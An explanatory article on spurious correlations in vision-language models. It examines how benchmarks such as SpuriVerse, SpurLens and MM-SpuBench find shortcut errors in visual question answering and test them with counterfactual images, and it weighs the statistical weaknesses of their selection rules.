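# Spurious correlations in large vision-language models: finding shortcut errors in visual question answering, and testing whether counterfactual training removes them

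## What a spurious correlation is when a model answers questions about images

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the data and an answer that holds often but not reliably. For example, photographs of open umbrellas often show wet weather, so a system trained on photographs can learn to treat an umbrella as a sign of rain. It will then get the weather wrong when somebody uses one for shade. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a more serious case, in which a model meant to find pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in a position that varies between hospitals.

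Vision-language models take an image and text as input and answer in text. Researchers test them mostly with visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question about an image.

### From image to answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, is typical. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), its encoder cuts the picture into square patches 14 pixels wide and computes a list of numbers, called a feature vector, for each patch. The projector, a small two-layer network, combines the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches and then 256 vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes these vectors as entering the language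 model's input "like the embedding of any other token". A token is a word or a piece of one. The language model then produces the answer one token at a time, computing the probability of every possible next token at each step.

The newer Qwen3-VL keeps this layout, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a different design for Meta's Llama models, with an extra "cross-attention" layer after every fourth layer of the language model. The text vectors draw on the image vectors through these extra layers, and the image never enters the prompt as tokens.

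The part of a model that connects vision to language can be very small. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that training about 50 million parameters was enough to give a frozen, text-only language model of 743 billion parameters a score of 71.4% on MMMU, a benchmark of expert-level questions with images. Much of what such a model uses to interpret a picture therefore comes from text it was trained on before it was given any images. The rest comes from very large amounts of image-text data. Qwen2.5-VL's pretraining covered about 4 trillion tokens, including cleaned web pages and image captions, and nobody has an inventory of which objects appear with which words in a corpus of that size.

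Nothing in this design separates the parts of an image that are evidence for the answer from the parts that only tend to appear alongside that evidence. Patches showing the umbrella and patches showing the sky reach the language model as the same kind of vector, and training favours whatever combination of them makes the right next word more probable.

Most of the tests are multiple choice. The model gets an image, a question and a few lettered options, and must reply with a letter. This format is useful for studying misleading cues because the wrong answer that goes with the cue is one of the options, so researchers know in advance which error to look for. The chance level is the score that random guessing would earn, 25% with four options and 50% with two. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the central study on this subject, puts chance on its questions at 40.7%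 but doesn't show how it was calculated. Its prompt template has four options, but some of its questions are yes-or-no, and chance would be about 40.7% if roughly 63% of the questions had two options and the rest had four. A model that simply didn't know the answers would score near chance, so a score well below it suggests either that something draws the model toward a particular wrong option or that the testers picked the questions because models had missed them.

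### The umbrella in the sunshine

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image of a person holding an umbrella in visible sunlight. When asked what the weather is like, the model answers "rainy" instead of "sunny".

The sunlight is the core feature, the part of the image that makes the right answer true. The umbrella is the cue, which often goes with an answer, here "rainy", but does not make that answer true. The spurious correlation is the link between umbrellas and rain across many photographs. A model takes a shortcut when it answers from the umbrella instead of the sky. A spurious correlation in the data does not always lead to a shortcut, because a model may have learned the link and still answer "sunny" whenever the sun is in view.

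A correct answer on a typical picture doesn't show whether the model used the cue or the core feature. In a picture of an umbrella in a downpour, both lead to "rainy", so telling them apart requires images where only one is present. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can tell if a target object, such as a fire hydrant, is in an image that may also contain a cue, such as a road. The object and the cue can each be present or absent, which gives four cells. In the umbrella example, rain is the object and the umbrella is the cue.

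| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Object present** (right answer: yes) | Hydrant on a road; rain with an umbrella. The shortcut gives the right answer. | Hydrant in a warehouse; rain without an umbrella. The shortcut gives a wrong "no". |
| **Object absent** (right answer: no) | Road without a hydrant; umbrella in sunshine. The shortcut gives a wrong "yes". | Neither hydrant nor road; sunshine without an umbrella. The shortcut gives the right answer. |

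The shortcut can cause errors only where object and cue disagree, in the top right and bottom left cells. An error there does not prove that the model used the shortcut, since a hydrant in a warehouse may be small or badly lit. Comparing the two cells in a row exposes the shortcut, because the comparison holds the object fixed and varies the cue. Hosseini and colleagues call the difference in the model's rate of "yes" answers between the two cells the spurious gap. In the top row, the gap measures how much the model's recognition of a real object depends on the cue. In the bottom row, it measures how much the cue alone makes the model report an object that is not there, an error called hallucination. The sunny scene with an umbrella belongs in the bottom row, and the natural comparison is the same scene without the umbrella.

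Overall accuracy can hide a large gap between a model's accuracy on images with the cue and its accuracy on images without it. Hosseini and colleagues show that if a share α of the images containing the object lack the cue, accuracy on the images with the cue exceeds overall accuracy by only α times the gap. In their hydrant example, Llama-3.2 recognises 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places, a gap of 13 points. If one hydrant photograph in ten lacked a street (a proportion chosen here for illustration), overall accuracy would be 94.7%, only 1.3 points below the accuracy on street scenes.

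### A formal definition

*MM-SpuBench* (2024), a benchmark of misleading cues for vision-language models, gives a definition in terms of probabilities. It divides the image x into core features, spurious features and noise, and does the same with the text y. The desired response is c. The letter z stands for a spurious attribute that image and text share but the response does not. In the benchmark's own example the image shows a boot in a bathroom, the question asks about the item next to the hygiene products, c is "a footwear object" and z is "a container for liquids". A spurious correlation exists when

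p(z | x_core, y_core, c) ≫ p(z | x_core, y_core).

Among cases with the same core image content and core question content, the attribute z is far more common in those with the response c than in the group as a whole. The benchmark defines multimodal spurious bias as the tendency to use this correlation when generating responses.

Suppose that among photographs with an overcast sky, one in ten contains an umbrella and one in ten shows rain, but six in ten of the rainy ones contain an umbrella. The left side of the inequality is then 0.6 and the right side is 0.1. By Bayes' rule, seeing an umbrella in one of these photographs also raises the probability of rain from 10% to 60%. Training a model to predict the right word therefore encourages it to use umbrellas as evidence of rain.

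The example uses an overcast sky because, strictly read, the definition covers cases in which the core features are necessary to the answer but leave some doubt about it. If they determined the response completely, learning c would add no information and the two sides would be equal. The definition fits the sunny umbrella less well, because there the sky determines the answer and the model still answers incorrectly. The spurious gap suits that case better, since it describes the model's answers and assumes nothing about how the training data were distributed.

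The benchmark's inequality also depends on the assumption that the skew comes from images. Under this assumption, certain objects appear disproportionately often in photographs of certain classes, while text is so varied that z is only weakly linked to any given response. Evidence on models' priors before they process an image, discussed below, casts some doubt on the claim about text.

### Why the older method does not carry over

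Research on spurious correlations developed around image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The standard test was Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) placed birds from photographs on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The combinations of label and background form four groups, and the researchers knew which group each picture belonged to. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A classifier with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

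Because the groups were labelled, Sagawa and colleagues could train the classifier to minimise its error on whichever group it did worst on. When they also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy reached 86.0%. A later survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), defines groups in general form as pairs of a class label and a spurious attribute, with every data point belonging to one such group.

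Yang and colleagues give two reasons why this does not transfer to models pretrained on web data. First, the classifier learned its shortcut from a skewed training set that the researchers had made, whereas a vision-language model has already learned its correlations in pretraining, and a newly built skewed set may not match any of them. Second, someone must name the cue and the answer beforehand and label both, which is possible for birds and backgrounds but hardly for every pair of things on the web. *MM-SpuBench* makes much the same point about test sets, which can be balanced for a cue only if the cue is already known.

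Hosseini and colleagues tested newer models on the old datasets, and their results partly support this. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which few of the blond people are men, older classifiers often scored below 50% on blond men, while Qwen2-VL scored above 96% with no training on the task. On Waterbirds, the models they tested did perform differently across backgrounds, but the birds are pasted onto backgrounds from other photos, and the unnatural images may account for some of the errors. Old benchmarks can therefore miss the cues that a pretrained model relies on, and can also make errors caused by artificial images look like reliance on a cue.

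### How spurious is an umbrella?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or from a third factor that drives both variables, rather than from a causal link between them. The correlation between umbrellas and rain hardly fits this definition, because rain causes people to open umbrellas. This causal link is a large part of why the umbrella works so well as a cue.

Machine learning researchers rarely apply the statistical standard. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and found 12 that used a causal definition. Researchers far more often objected to a correlation because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does social or ethical harm (80) or is one a human would not use (53). One paper could count under several headings. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends on what the developer wants from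 the model and is rarely a property of the data alone. They also point out that a correlation can be spurious in the technical sense and still useful. For example, the moon governs both the height of the tides and the brightness of the night, so one could predict the tide from the moonlight fairly well.

Bell and Wang point out a weakness in generalisation, the most popular criterion: no correlation holds under every possible distribution of data, so the criterion means little until somebody specifies which new conditions count. Other papers instead define spurious features by the errors they cause. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) acknowledges that a proper definition is difficult and calls a feature harmful if it is enough, by itself, to trigger a class when the object is absent. In one of its examples, a classifier labels a bee on a bird feeder "hummingbird". *Spawrious* (2023) uses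 the same test and adds that people use context too.

Yang and colleagues look for similar cases, in which a model relies too much on a "dominant" correlation that may be relevant but is not generally reliable. This seems the right way to describe the umbrella. It is weaker evidence of rain than the sky, and the mistake is to let it override the sky when both are visible. This matters for any attempt at correction, because the umbrella may be the best evidence in a photograph cropped to exclude the sky, and a model that had stopped using umbrellas altogether would do worse on it.

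### Cues and prior expectations

A model can also answer incorrectly when the scene contains no misleading object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fifth leg to pictures of dogs and other mammals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked models to count. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of subject, and about three quarters of their answers matched the usual number.

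The model errs here because of a prior, an expectation formed in training that dogs have four legs. An editor can remove an umbrella from a picture without changing the weather, but the expectation about legs is tied to the dog itself, which must stay in the picture for the question to make sense. *CounterCount* (2026), which also tests counting, traces such expectations to the language model inside the system, whose knowledge of typical objects can outweigh what the image shows. Vo and colleagues found some direct evidence that text plays a role, since accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name into the altered image. *MM-SpuBench*'s assumption that language contributes little looks doubtful here, at least for famous subjects.

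The boundary between cue and prior is not sharp. Masking the background of the altered pictures raised accuracy by 21.09 points, which suggests that the background helps trigger the expected answer. Vo and colleagues also drew grids of dice-like cells that existed nowhere on the internet and changed a single cell. Models often answered as if the changed cell followed the pattern of its neighbours, an expectation they can only have taken from the image itself.

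### Two kinds of counterfactual image

A counterfactual image differs from another in one chosen respect, which may or may not change the correct answer to a question. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019), which predates large vision-language models, used both kinds of image. In its "invariant edits", software erased an object irrelevant to the question, such as a person when the question was about the colour of a surfboard, so the answer should stay the same. In its "covariant edits", software erased one of the objects that the question asked the model to count, so the answer should drop by one.

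On the invariant edits, any change of answer counts against the model, even a change from wrong to right. The simplest of the three models Agarwal and colleagues tested made that change in 6.9% of cases. They calculate that it would have happened in only about 0.013% of cases if the erased object had no influence and the edit had simply made the model switch at random among its 3,000 possible answers.

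A test needs both kinds of edit. A model that answered "sunny" to every question about the weather would pass any test that only removes umbrellas from sunny scenes, but it would fail if the sunshine were changed to rain. Another model may answer correctly every time sun is changed to rain in scenes without umbrellas, yet answer wrongly when an umbrella appears. The SpuriVerse images are of the first kind, with the cue present in one set and absent in the other, and the same right answer in both.

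### Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters

Researchers can use counterfactual images to fine-tune a model as well as to test it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples, and full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer weights. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. The rank r, the inner dimension that B and A share, limits how complex the correction can be. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. Yang and colleagues used a rank of 16. For a square matrix 3,584 numbers wide, the width of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this gives 114,688 trainable numbers beside 12.8 million frozen ones. They added these corrections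 to the vision layers as well as the language layers, so the training could change both how the model encodes a picture and how much weight it gives the umbrella relative to the sky.

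## Finding errors that may come from a misleading cue

Before researchers can test whether a model depends on a cue, or train against it, they need to know which cue to look for. The makers of Waterbirds chose their cue, but researchers studying a model pretrained on the web have to search for one. Yang and colleagues started from questions that a strong model had answered incorrectly, Hosseini and colleagues from lists of things that tend to appear in the same photograph, and *MM-SpuBench* from pictures that an image classifier had mislabelled. These searches find only cues that a model might depend on. For example, an umbrella may appear in a photograph that a model got wrong and have nothing to do with the error.

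### Starting from wrong answers

Yang and colleagues collected 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four public benchmarks. SEED-Bench and its successor SEED-Bench-2 test a broad range of image-understanding skills. A-OKVQA questions require knowledge of the world as well as the image, and NaturalBench pairs natural photographs with questions that are hard for models. The researchers gave every question to GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, and told it to reply with only a letter. It answered 11,225 incorrectly, about one in five.

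Starting from errors avoids having to guess which cues matter. Every candidate comes from a realistic question that a strong model got wrong, and the questions cover actions, weather and posture as well as objects. However, this method would miss any cue that agreed with the right answer throughout the four benchmarks, because relying on it would cause no errors there.

GPT-4o itself did the first round of sorting the errors by cause. The system prompt included an instruction to determine whether an error came primarily from a spurious correlation. The user prompt contained the image, the question, the options, the wrong answer and the right one, followed by the statement "The error is most likely due to spurious correlation" and a request for the top two attributes that the model "may have used" to reach the wrong answer. After this round, 1,717 errors remained.

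That prompt is leading because it states the conclusion that GPT-4o is supposed to check, and it contains no instruction for rejecting a case. GPT-4o still accepted only 15% of the errors, so it must have had some way to reject the others, but Yang and colleagues do not explain what counted as a rejection. This makes the 15% hard to interpret.

GPT-4o also had no special knowledge of the cause, because the second call included no record of the computation that had produced the wrong answer, and the prompt attributed the error to an unnamed "Large Multi-modal Model". GPT-4o could only propose a plausible link between the picture and the wrong answer. Most photographs contain many objects, and at least one will often have some association with the model's wrong answer.

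### What the annotators did

Two members of the research team then reviewed the 1,717 cases. They had to confirm that a spurious correlation could explain the error and, where necessary, correct GPT-4o's description of the cue. They worked in an interface with five steps:

1. The screen shows the image and the question, with GPT-4o's answer and the correct answer.
2. The annotator loads the cues that GPT-4o proposed earlier, or requests new ones, and edits them in a text box.
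3. The annotator has the software write two one-sentence descriptions of a scene, one with the cue and one without it. The correct answer to the question stays the same in both.
4. An image generator turns the descriptions into pictures. If the pictures do not match the descriptions, the annotator goes back and rewrites them.
5. The annotator can look at how models answer the question on one picture with the cue and one without.

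One risk in the last step is that an annotator who sees that the models answered correctly despite the cue could go back and describe a more misleading scene. Yang and colleagues mention going back only when a picture failed to match its description, but the interface does not prevent annotators from also going back to mislead the models.

The annotators accepted 194 cases. A final test with the generated images, described in the next section, reduced these to the 124 anchors that make up SpuriVerse. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

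| Stage | Cases left | Share of the previous stage | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions put to GPT-4o | 55,911 | – | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 11,225 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Errors that GPT-4o attributed to a cue | 1,717 | 15.3% | 3.1% |
| Attributions that the annotators accepted | 194 | 11.3% | 0.35% |
| Cases that passed the test with generated images | 124 | 63.9% | 0.22% |

### What the drop from 1,717 to 194 means

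The annotators rejected 1,523 of GPT-4o's attributions, almost nine in ten. This suggests that GPT-4o attributes errors to cues far too readily, at least when the prompt encourages it to. Some of the rejections may also reflect ambiguous questions or mistakes in a benchmark's answer key, which a careful annotator would discard whatever cause GPT-4o had proposed. Yang and colleagues do not break the rejections down by reason, so it is unclear how many were due to a wrong cause rather than a bad question.

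Like GPT-4o, the annotators could not observe what caused an error, so they judged whether a cue could plausibly explain it, using a stricter standard than GPT-4o had. Nearly two thirds of the 194 cases they accepted later passed the test with generated images, which suggests that their judgement was informative. A proper comparison would also test a sample of the rejected cases, but the researchers generated images only for the accepted ones.

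On these figures, machine attribution saves labour but is poor evidence that an error came from a spurious correlation. It reduced the number of errors that people had to review from 11,225 to 1,717, but the annotators rejected most of those 1,717. The researchers therefore could not have relied on machine attribution alone to report that 15% of GPT-4o's errors came from spurious correlations.

The count of 194 does not show how common such errors are, because the annotators never saw the 9,508 errors that GPT-4o had filtered out. If a cue caused only 2% of those, there would be about 190 more cases, roughly doubling the total.

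Yang and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Other annotators might have decided differently, and the pool may favour correlations close to GPT-4o's training data because it consists only of that model's errors. They argue that the final test reduces the second problem because it involves Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max as well as GPT-4o. But the test can only remove cases from the pool, so it cannot add a cue that misleads Gemini but never misled GPT-4o.

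### Six kinds of error

The researchers gave the full list of 124 anchors to GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, and asked it to work out a taxonomy. They then checked each label by hand. The resulting taxonomy has six categories.

| Category | Example of the error | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual predominance | The model gets the action of someone sitting in a corner wrong because another figure is jumping in the centre | 37.1% |
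| Object co-occurrence | A person walking with ski poles is "skiing" | 33.1% |
| Contextual cues | A person near a lake is "wet" | 28.2% for this category and the next two together |
| Physical properties | A scarf is a "stuffed toy" | |
| Visual resemblance | A mannequin is a "real person" | |
| Spatial relationships | One person is "kicking" another because their legs are close together | 1.6% (2 cases) |

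The ski poles and the lake are cues as defined earlier, and removing either from the scene would not change the right answer.

The largest category is harder to attribute to a misleading cue. When a model describes the jumper instead of the sitter, it may have failed to work out which person the question was about. A correlation could still explain the error. People mostly ask about whatever is prominent in a picture, so a model may learn in training that the right answer usually concerns the figure in the middle. That would be a different kind of shortcut from inferring rain from an umbrella, because it links an object's position to its relevance and doesn't favor any particular wrong answer.

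It is even more doubtful that errors caused by visual resemblance count as spurious correlations. A mannequin is designed to look like a person, and somebody glancing at the photograph could make the same mistake as the model. The misleading feature, a human shape, belongs to the object the question is about. Any failure to recognise an object involves some feature that the object shares with the wrong answer, so if this counts as a spurious correlation, ordinary misperception does too. The same problem arises with the scarf that a model takes for a stuffed toy, because the misleading texture belongs to the scarf itself.

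Only co-occurring objects and contextual cues clearly match the definition. Co-occurring objects account for a third of the anchors. Contextual cues and two other categories together account for the remaining 28.2%, so at most about three fifths of the anchors clearly match. Training on SpuriVerse may therefore teach a model several things, including to look for the right person and to examine objects more closely.

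Human judgement does not settle which features belong to an object and which are only cues, because people's answers depend on how the question is worded. In preparing *Salient ImageNet* (2021), an earlier effort to find spurious features in image classifiers, Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers to separate core features from spurious ones. They first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is recognisable without them. Singla and Feizi switched to asking whether a feature was part of the object's definition, which made limbs a core feature.

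SpuriVerse's working criterion resembles the abandoned definition. An annotator has to describe two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the attribute and one without it. A dog's legs would meet this criterion, because the correct answer is still "dog" when the legs are hidden. The two annotators knew what they were looking for, which probably kept out cases this odd, but that doesn't show how outsiders would have sorted the mannequins.

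### Starting from a list of likely cues

SpurLens, a pipeline built by Hosseini and colleagues, starts with a target object, such as a bird, and a large set of images that people have already labeled for whether the object is present. It does not need any wrong answers to start. The researchers use only images that contain the object to study recognition, and only images without it to study hallucination. They applied the method to classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject, and to COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

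Earlier work on ImageNet relied on people to inspect a classifier's internal features and decide which were spurious. It found no spurious cues for nearly two thirds of the classes. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the inspection with a four-step search.

For each target class, GPT-4 proposes 32 objects or background elements that commonly appear in pictures of the target. The researchers then merge duplicates and delete any candidate that shares a word with the target's name.

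**Filter.** GPT-4 then answers a series of yes-or-no questions about each candidate. Some test whether it meets the definition of a cue, which must be able to exist without the target, must not be part of it, and must not be something that nearly every target has. Others remove candidates that would cause problems later, such as "sunlight", because no one can say which pixels it occupies, and "liana", because few people know the word. Another question removes objects that look like the target, such as a knife when the target is a fork.

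**Rank.** An object detector called OWLv2 searches every image for every remaining candidate. OWLv2 accepts free text, so it is not restricted to a fixed list of objects. It returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The score of image I for cue f is the highest confidence among the boxes with that label, or zero if there are none:

S(f, I) = max({0} ∪ {c : OWLv2 finds f in I with confidence c}).

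Sorting the images by this score puts photographs that clearly show a bird feeder at one end and photographs without one at the other.

The researchers take the K highest-ranked and K lowest-ranked images, where K is 50 for ImageNet and 100 for COCO. They ask the vision-language model whether the target is present, using three wordings of the question, and compute the spurious gap for each candidate. The candidate with the largest gap becomes the cue for that class and model. For LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and the target "bird", the selected cue was "feeder".

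This procedure has advantages over collecting errors. It uses real photographs, names each cue in plain language and needs no annotators. The researchers can repeat it for each new model, so the cues do not depend on what misled GPT-4o. It can also find cues that would cause few errors because they usually help, such as the street around a fire hydrant.

### Where the ranking can go wrong

A feeder detector may also rely on shortcuts, such as reporting a feeder wherever there is a bird and a garden. Hosseini and colleagues therefore had people check the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked images for 20 COCO classes and 25 ImageNet classes. People agreed with the detector on 93% of the COCO images and 90% of the ImageNet images.

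Those averages combine the two ends of the ranking, where agreement differed. People agreed with the detector on 96% and 95% of the images that supposedly lacked the cue, but on 89% and 84% of those that supposedly showed it. So in about one in six of the top-ranked ImageNet images, people did not see the cue that the detector had reported. The check also covered only the ten most extreme images at each end, where a detector should be most reliable, while the experiments used 50 or 100.

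As a second check, the researchers had people, instead of the detector, label the images for 20 pairs of object and cue from COCO, and recalculated the gaps with K at 50. These gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with those based on the detector's labels. The detector's mistakes therefore seem to have little effect on which cues appear strong, at least on COCO, which is the easier of the two datasets for the detector. COCO's existing human labels often miss keyboards, dining tables and sports balls. A model that correctly reported one of these would seem to be hallucinating, so the researchers left these classes out of the hallucination tests.

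Choosing the largest gap from a list also favours gaps that are large partly by chance. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90% of photographs, no matter what else they show. The difference between two random sets of 50 photographs would still vary, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and the largest of twenty independent differences would average about 11 points. In practice, rankings for different cues overlap, so the differences are not independent and the effect of selection is probably smaller. Hosseini and colleagues rightly compared their results with a random baseline and concluded that the gaps they detect are statistically significant, but the size of a gap selected this way is still likely to be somewhat inflated.

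The filters can also remove cues that a model is likely to rely on. One example in the filtering prompts treats a train and a railroad as inseparable, which would remove the railroad as a cue for trains because photographs of trains without tracks are too scarce for a comparison. Yet a model has more reason to rely on a railroad than on almost anything else near a train. The search therefore misses some of the strongest correlations, and Hosseini and colleagues accept that filtering probably lowered the largest gaps they could measure. They designed SpurLens for precision, so a cue it reports is probably real, but a cue's absence from the results is only weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on it.

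The proposals depend on which things GPT-4 associates with each other. To measure this dependence, Hosseini and colleagues had two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B, produce their own lists, and compared the lists by word similarity. For COCO, about 42% of the other models' proposals had a near-equivalent on GPT-4's list, and about 62% had at least a closely related one. For a set of ImageNet classes with strong cues, the figures were about 50% and 68%. Hosseini and colleagues consider this substantial overlap, but more than half of the other models' COCO proposals had no near-equivalent on GPT-4's list, so a search based on a different language model would have covered a partly different set of cues.

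### Starting from a classifier's mistakes

*MM-SpuBench* also starts from errors, but they come from CLIP rather than a vision-language model. CLIP is an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and many vision-language models have reused its encoder. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the name of every possible label and picking the best match. *MM-SpuBench* looked for pictures where the best match was wrong.

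They then gave GPT-4 the true label and the wrong one. It derived up to five core attributes, such as the object's shape and colour, from the true label, and up to five spurious attributes from the wrong label. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, assigned each picture one or two of nine types of spurious correlation: background, texture and noise, co-occurring objects, relative size, colour, orientation, lighting and shadows, perspective and angle, and shape. GPT-4V then wrote a multiple-choice question that refers to the object by its position or surroundings instead of naming it. One option follows from the core attributes, and the other three are as misleading as GPT-4V could make them. The makers then removed questions that conflicted with human knowledge, leaving 2,400.

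This approach yields many more questions than SpuriVerse's 124 anchors, with little human labour. It is also a sensible way to look for errors in a model that uses CLIP's encoder, because the model may share CLIP's confusions. This reason is weaker for a model with another encoder.

As in SpuriVerse, GPT-4V is told that a spurious cue caused the error. It must list the spurious attributes "that are causing the misclassification", and has no way to answer that there were none. This matters more here because many of the pictures may be hard to recognise for other reasons. The main source is ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from unusual angles and in unusual places. Other sources include black-and-white sketches, artistic renditions and photographs with artificial noise or blur. CLIP could mislabel a sketch only because the colour and texture it needs are missing, and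 GPT-4V would still have to name a spurious cue.

In one of the benchmark's examples, CLIP often labels a cork as a wine bottle or a wine glass. The benchmark's makers attribute this to context, and they may be right. But the classifier can give only one label, so if a bottle stands beside the cork, "wine bottle" may be a correct label for the bottle instead of a wrong one for the cork.

People checked whether each finished question and its answer made sense, but not whether the listed cue had misled CLIP. SpuriVerse's annotators did consider the cause of the error, and they rejected nearly nine in ten of the proposals they reviewed. That rate may not apply to this benchmark, whose proposals came from different prompts and pictures, but it is a reason to treat the benchmark's spurious attributes as guesses.

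Yang and colleagues raise a separate objection to the form of the questions. They describe the task as choosing which of four features, one core and three spurious, best identifies an object. A model could recognise the object from its core features and still pick a spurious one when asked, so a wrong choice does not show how the model recognised the object.

### What each search leaves out

The person walking with ski poles shows that a method's starting point affects which errors it can find. SpuriVerse includes the case because GPT-4o happened to get it wrong. SpurLens would be very unlikely to find it. COCO has a class for skis, but "ski pole" shares a word with that name, and the pipeline tests only whether an object is present, not what somebody is doing. Questions about the identity of a single object, as in *MM-SpuBench*, would not reveal the error either. SpuriVerse also has a category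 for the mannequin case, while the SpurLens filter for look-alikes is meant to exclude such pairs.

All these searches are limited by their reliance on GPT-4 or a closely related model to put the cue into words. A language model asked what appears in pictures of birds will list feeders and branches, because people write about them. It is much less likely to list a watermark, a camera's typical grain or the metal token that revealed which hospital took the chest X-rays. GPT-4o might detect the token on the patient's shoulder when shown the X-ray and the wrong diagnosis, but it would also have to link the token to the hospital's rate of pneumonia, which the image doesn't show.

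## Testing the suspicion with counterfactual images

For each of the 194 errors the annotators accepted, Yang and colleagues had a cue and a plausible explanation of how it had misled GPT-4o. In the umbrella case, they suspected that the model had associated the umbrella with rain and ignored the sunlight. But the sun may have been too faint in that photograph, or GPT-4o may be bad at judging the weather. All three explanations fit the one wrong answer the researchers had seen, so studying the photograph more closely won't settle which is right.

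*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) describes a user study of tools that group together images on which a model does badly. Different participants formed different hypotheses about the same group, and they did not always find the right explanation even when the images clearly had something in common.

The model's own explanation is no more reliable. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) proposed treating such an explanation as a hypothesis that an edited image can refute. A larger follow-up study, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026), includes an example in which a model justified its answer by citing the strings of a racket. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the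 same answer and still mentioned strings. The best of six models gave an answer and explanation that were both consistent with the edited picture only about 60% of the time.

Editing the image can distinguish between the competing explanations. The researcher removes the umbrella, leaves the sunshine and asks the model the same question again. If the umbrella caused the error, the model should now do better, but if the model is bad at judging the weather, it should do about as badly as before.

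### From one cue to twenty pictures

Yang and colleagues applied the intervention to newly generated scenes. They gave GPT-4o the original image, the question, the right answer and the cue to get each pair of scene descriptions. The second description adds the cue to the first "while maintaining the same context". For the umbrella cue, the pair might be "a person stands in a sunny park" and "a person with an umbrella stands in a sunny park". The right answer is "sunny" for both.

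Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then generated ten pictures from each sentence, and people checked that the pictures contained the right features. The 194 cases required 3,880 pictures, which cost $310.40 at 8 cents each.

Finally, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the original question about all twenty pictures. Let Acc(f, G, s) be the share of pictures in group G for which model f answers question s correctly. Yang and colleagues kept a case if

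max over f of [Acc(f, G_core, s) − Acc(f, G_spurious, s)] ≥ 0.3,

where G_core is the cue-free group and G_spurious is the cue-present group. In other words, accuracy had to be at least 30 percentage points lower with the cue than without it, for at least one of the three models. Of the 194 cases, 124 passed. Each contributes its original question and its ten cue-present pictures to SpuriVerse, which makes 1,364 questions in total.

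The counts in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Model | "Sunny" without an umbrella | "Sunny" with an umbrella | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 40 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 points |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | −10 points |

Only GPT-4o's result would keep the umbrella in the benchmark. If GPT-4o had answered correctly for only four pictures in each group, its gap would be zero, which would suggest that it judges the weather poorly in these pictures with or without an umbrella. The rule would also keep a case where only Gemini's gap reached 30 points, even though the search started from a GPT-4o error.

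### How often a harmless cue would pass

With ten pictures in each group, a gap of 30 points is a difference of only three pictures, which can arise by chance. Yang and colleagues do not report how often a harmless cue would pass, so this calculation is not theirs. Suppose the cue has no effect, the model is right half the time in both groups, and its answers to different pictures are independent. Let X be the number of correct answers without the cue and Y the number with it. The case passes if X − Y is at least 3, which is the same as X + (10 − Y) being at least 13. That sum has the same distribution as the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, so a harmless cue would pass with probability 13.2%.

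Testing a harmless cue on three models raises the chance of a false positive. If the results were independent, the cue would reach the threshold in at least one model with probability 1 − (1 − 0.132)³, or about 35%. The risk is lower when a model's accuracy is well above 50%, because its scores then vary less.

| Accuracy in both groups | One model passes the cue | At least one of three independent models does |
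|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.2% | 34.5% |
| 80% | 7.8% | 21.7% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 8.7% |

The models are not independent. They are tested on the same pictures and probably have difficulty with many of the same ones, so the true figure should lie between the two columns. If they always gave the same answers, the true figure would equal the figure for one model.

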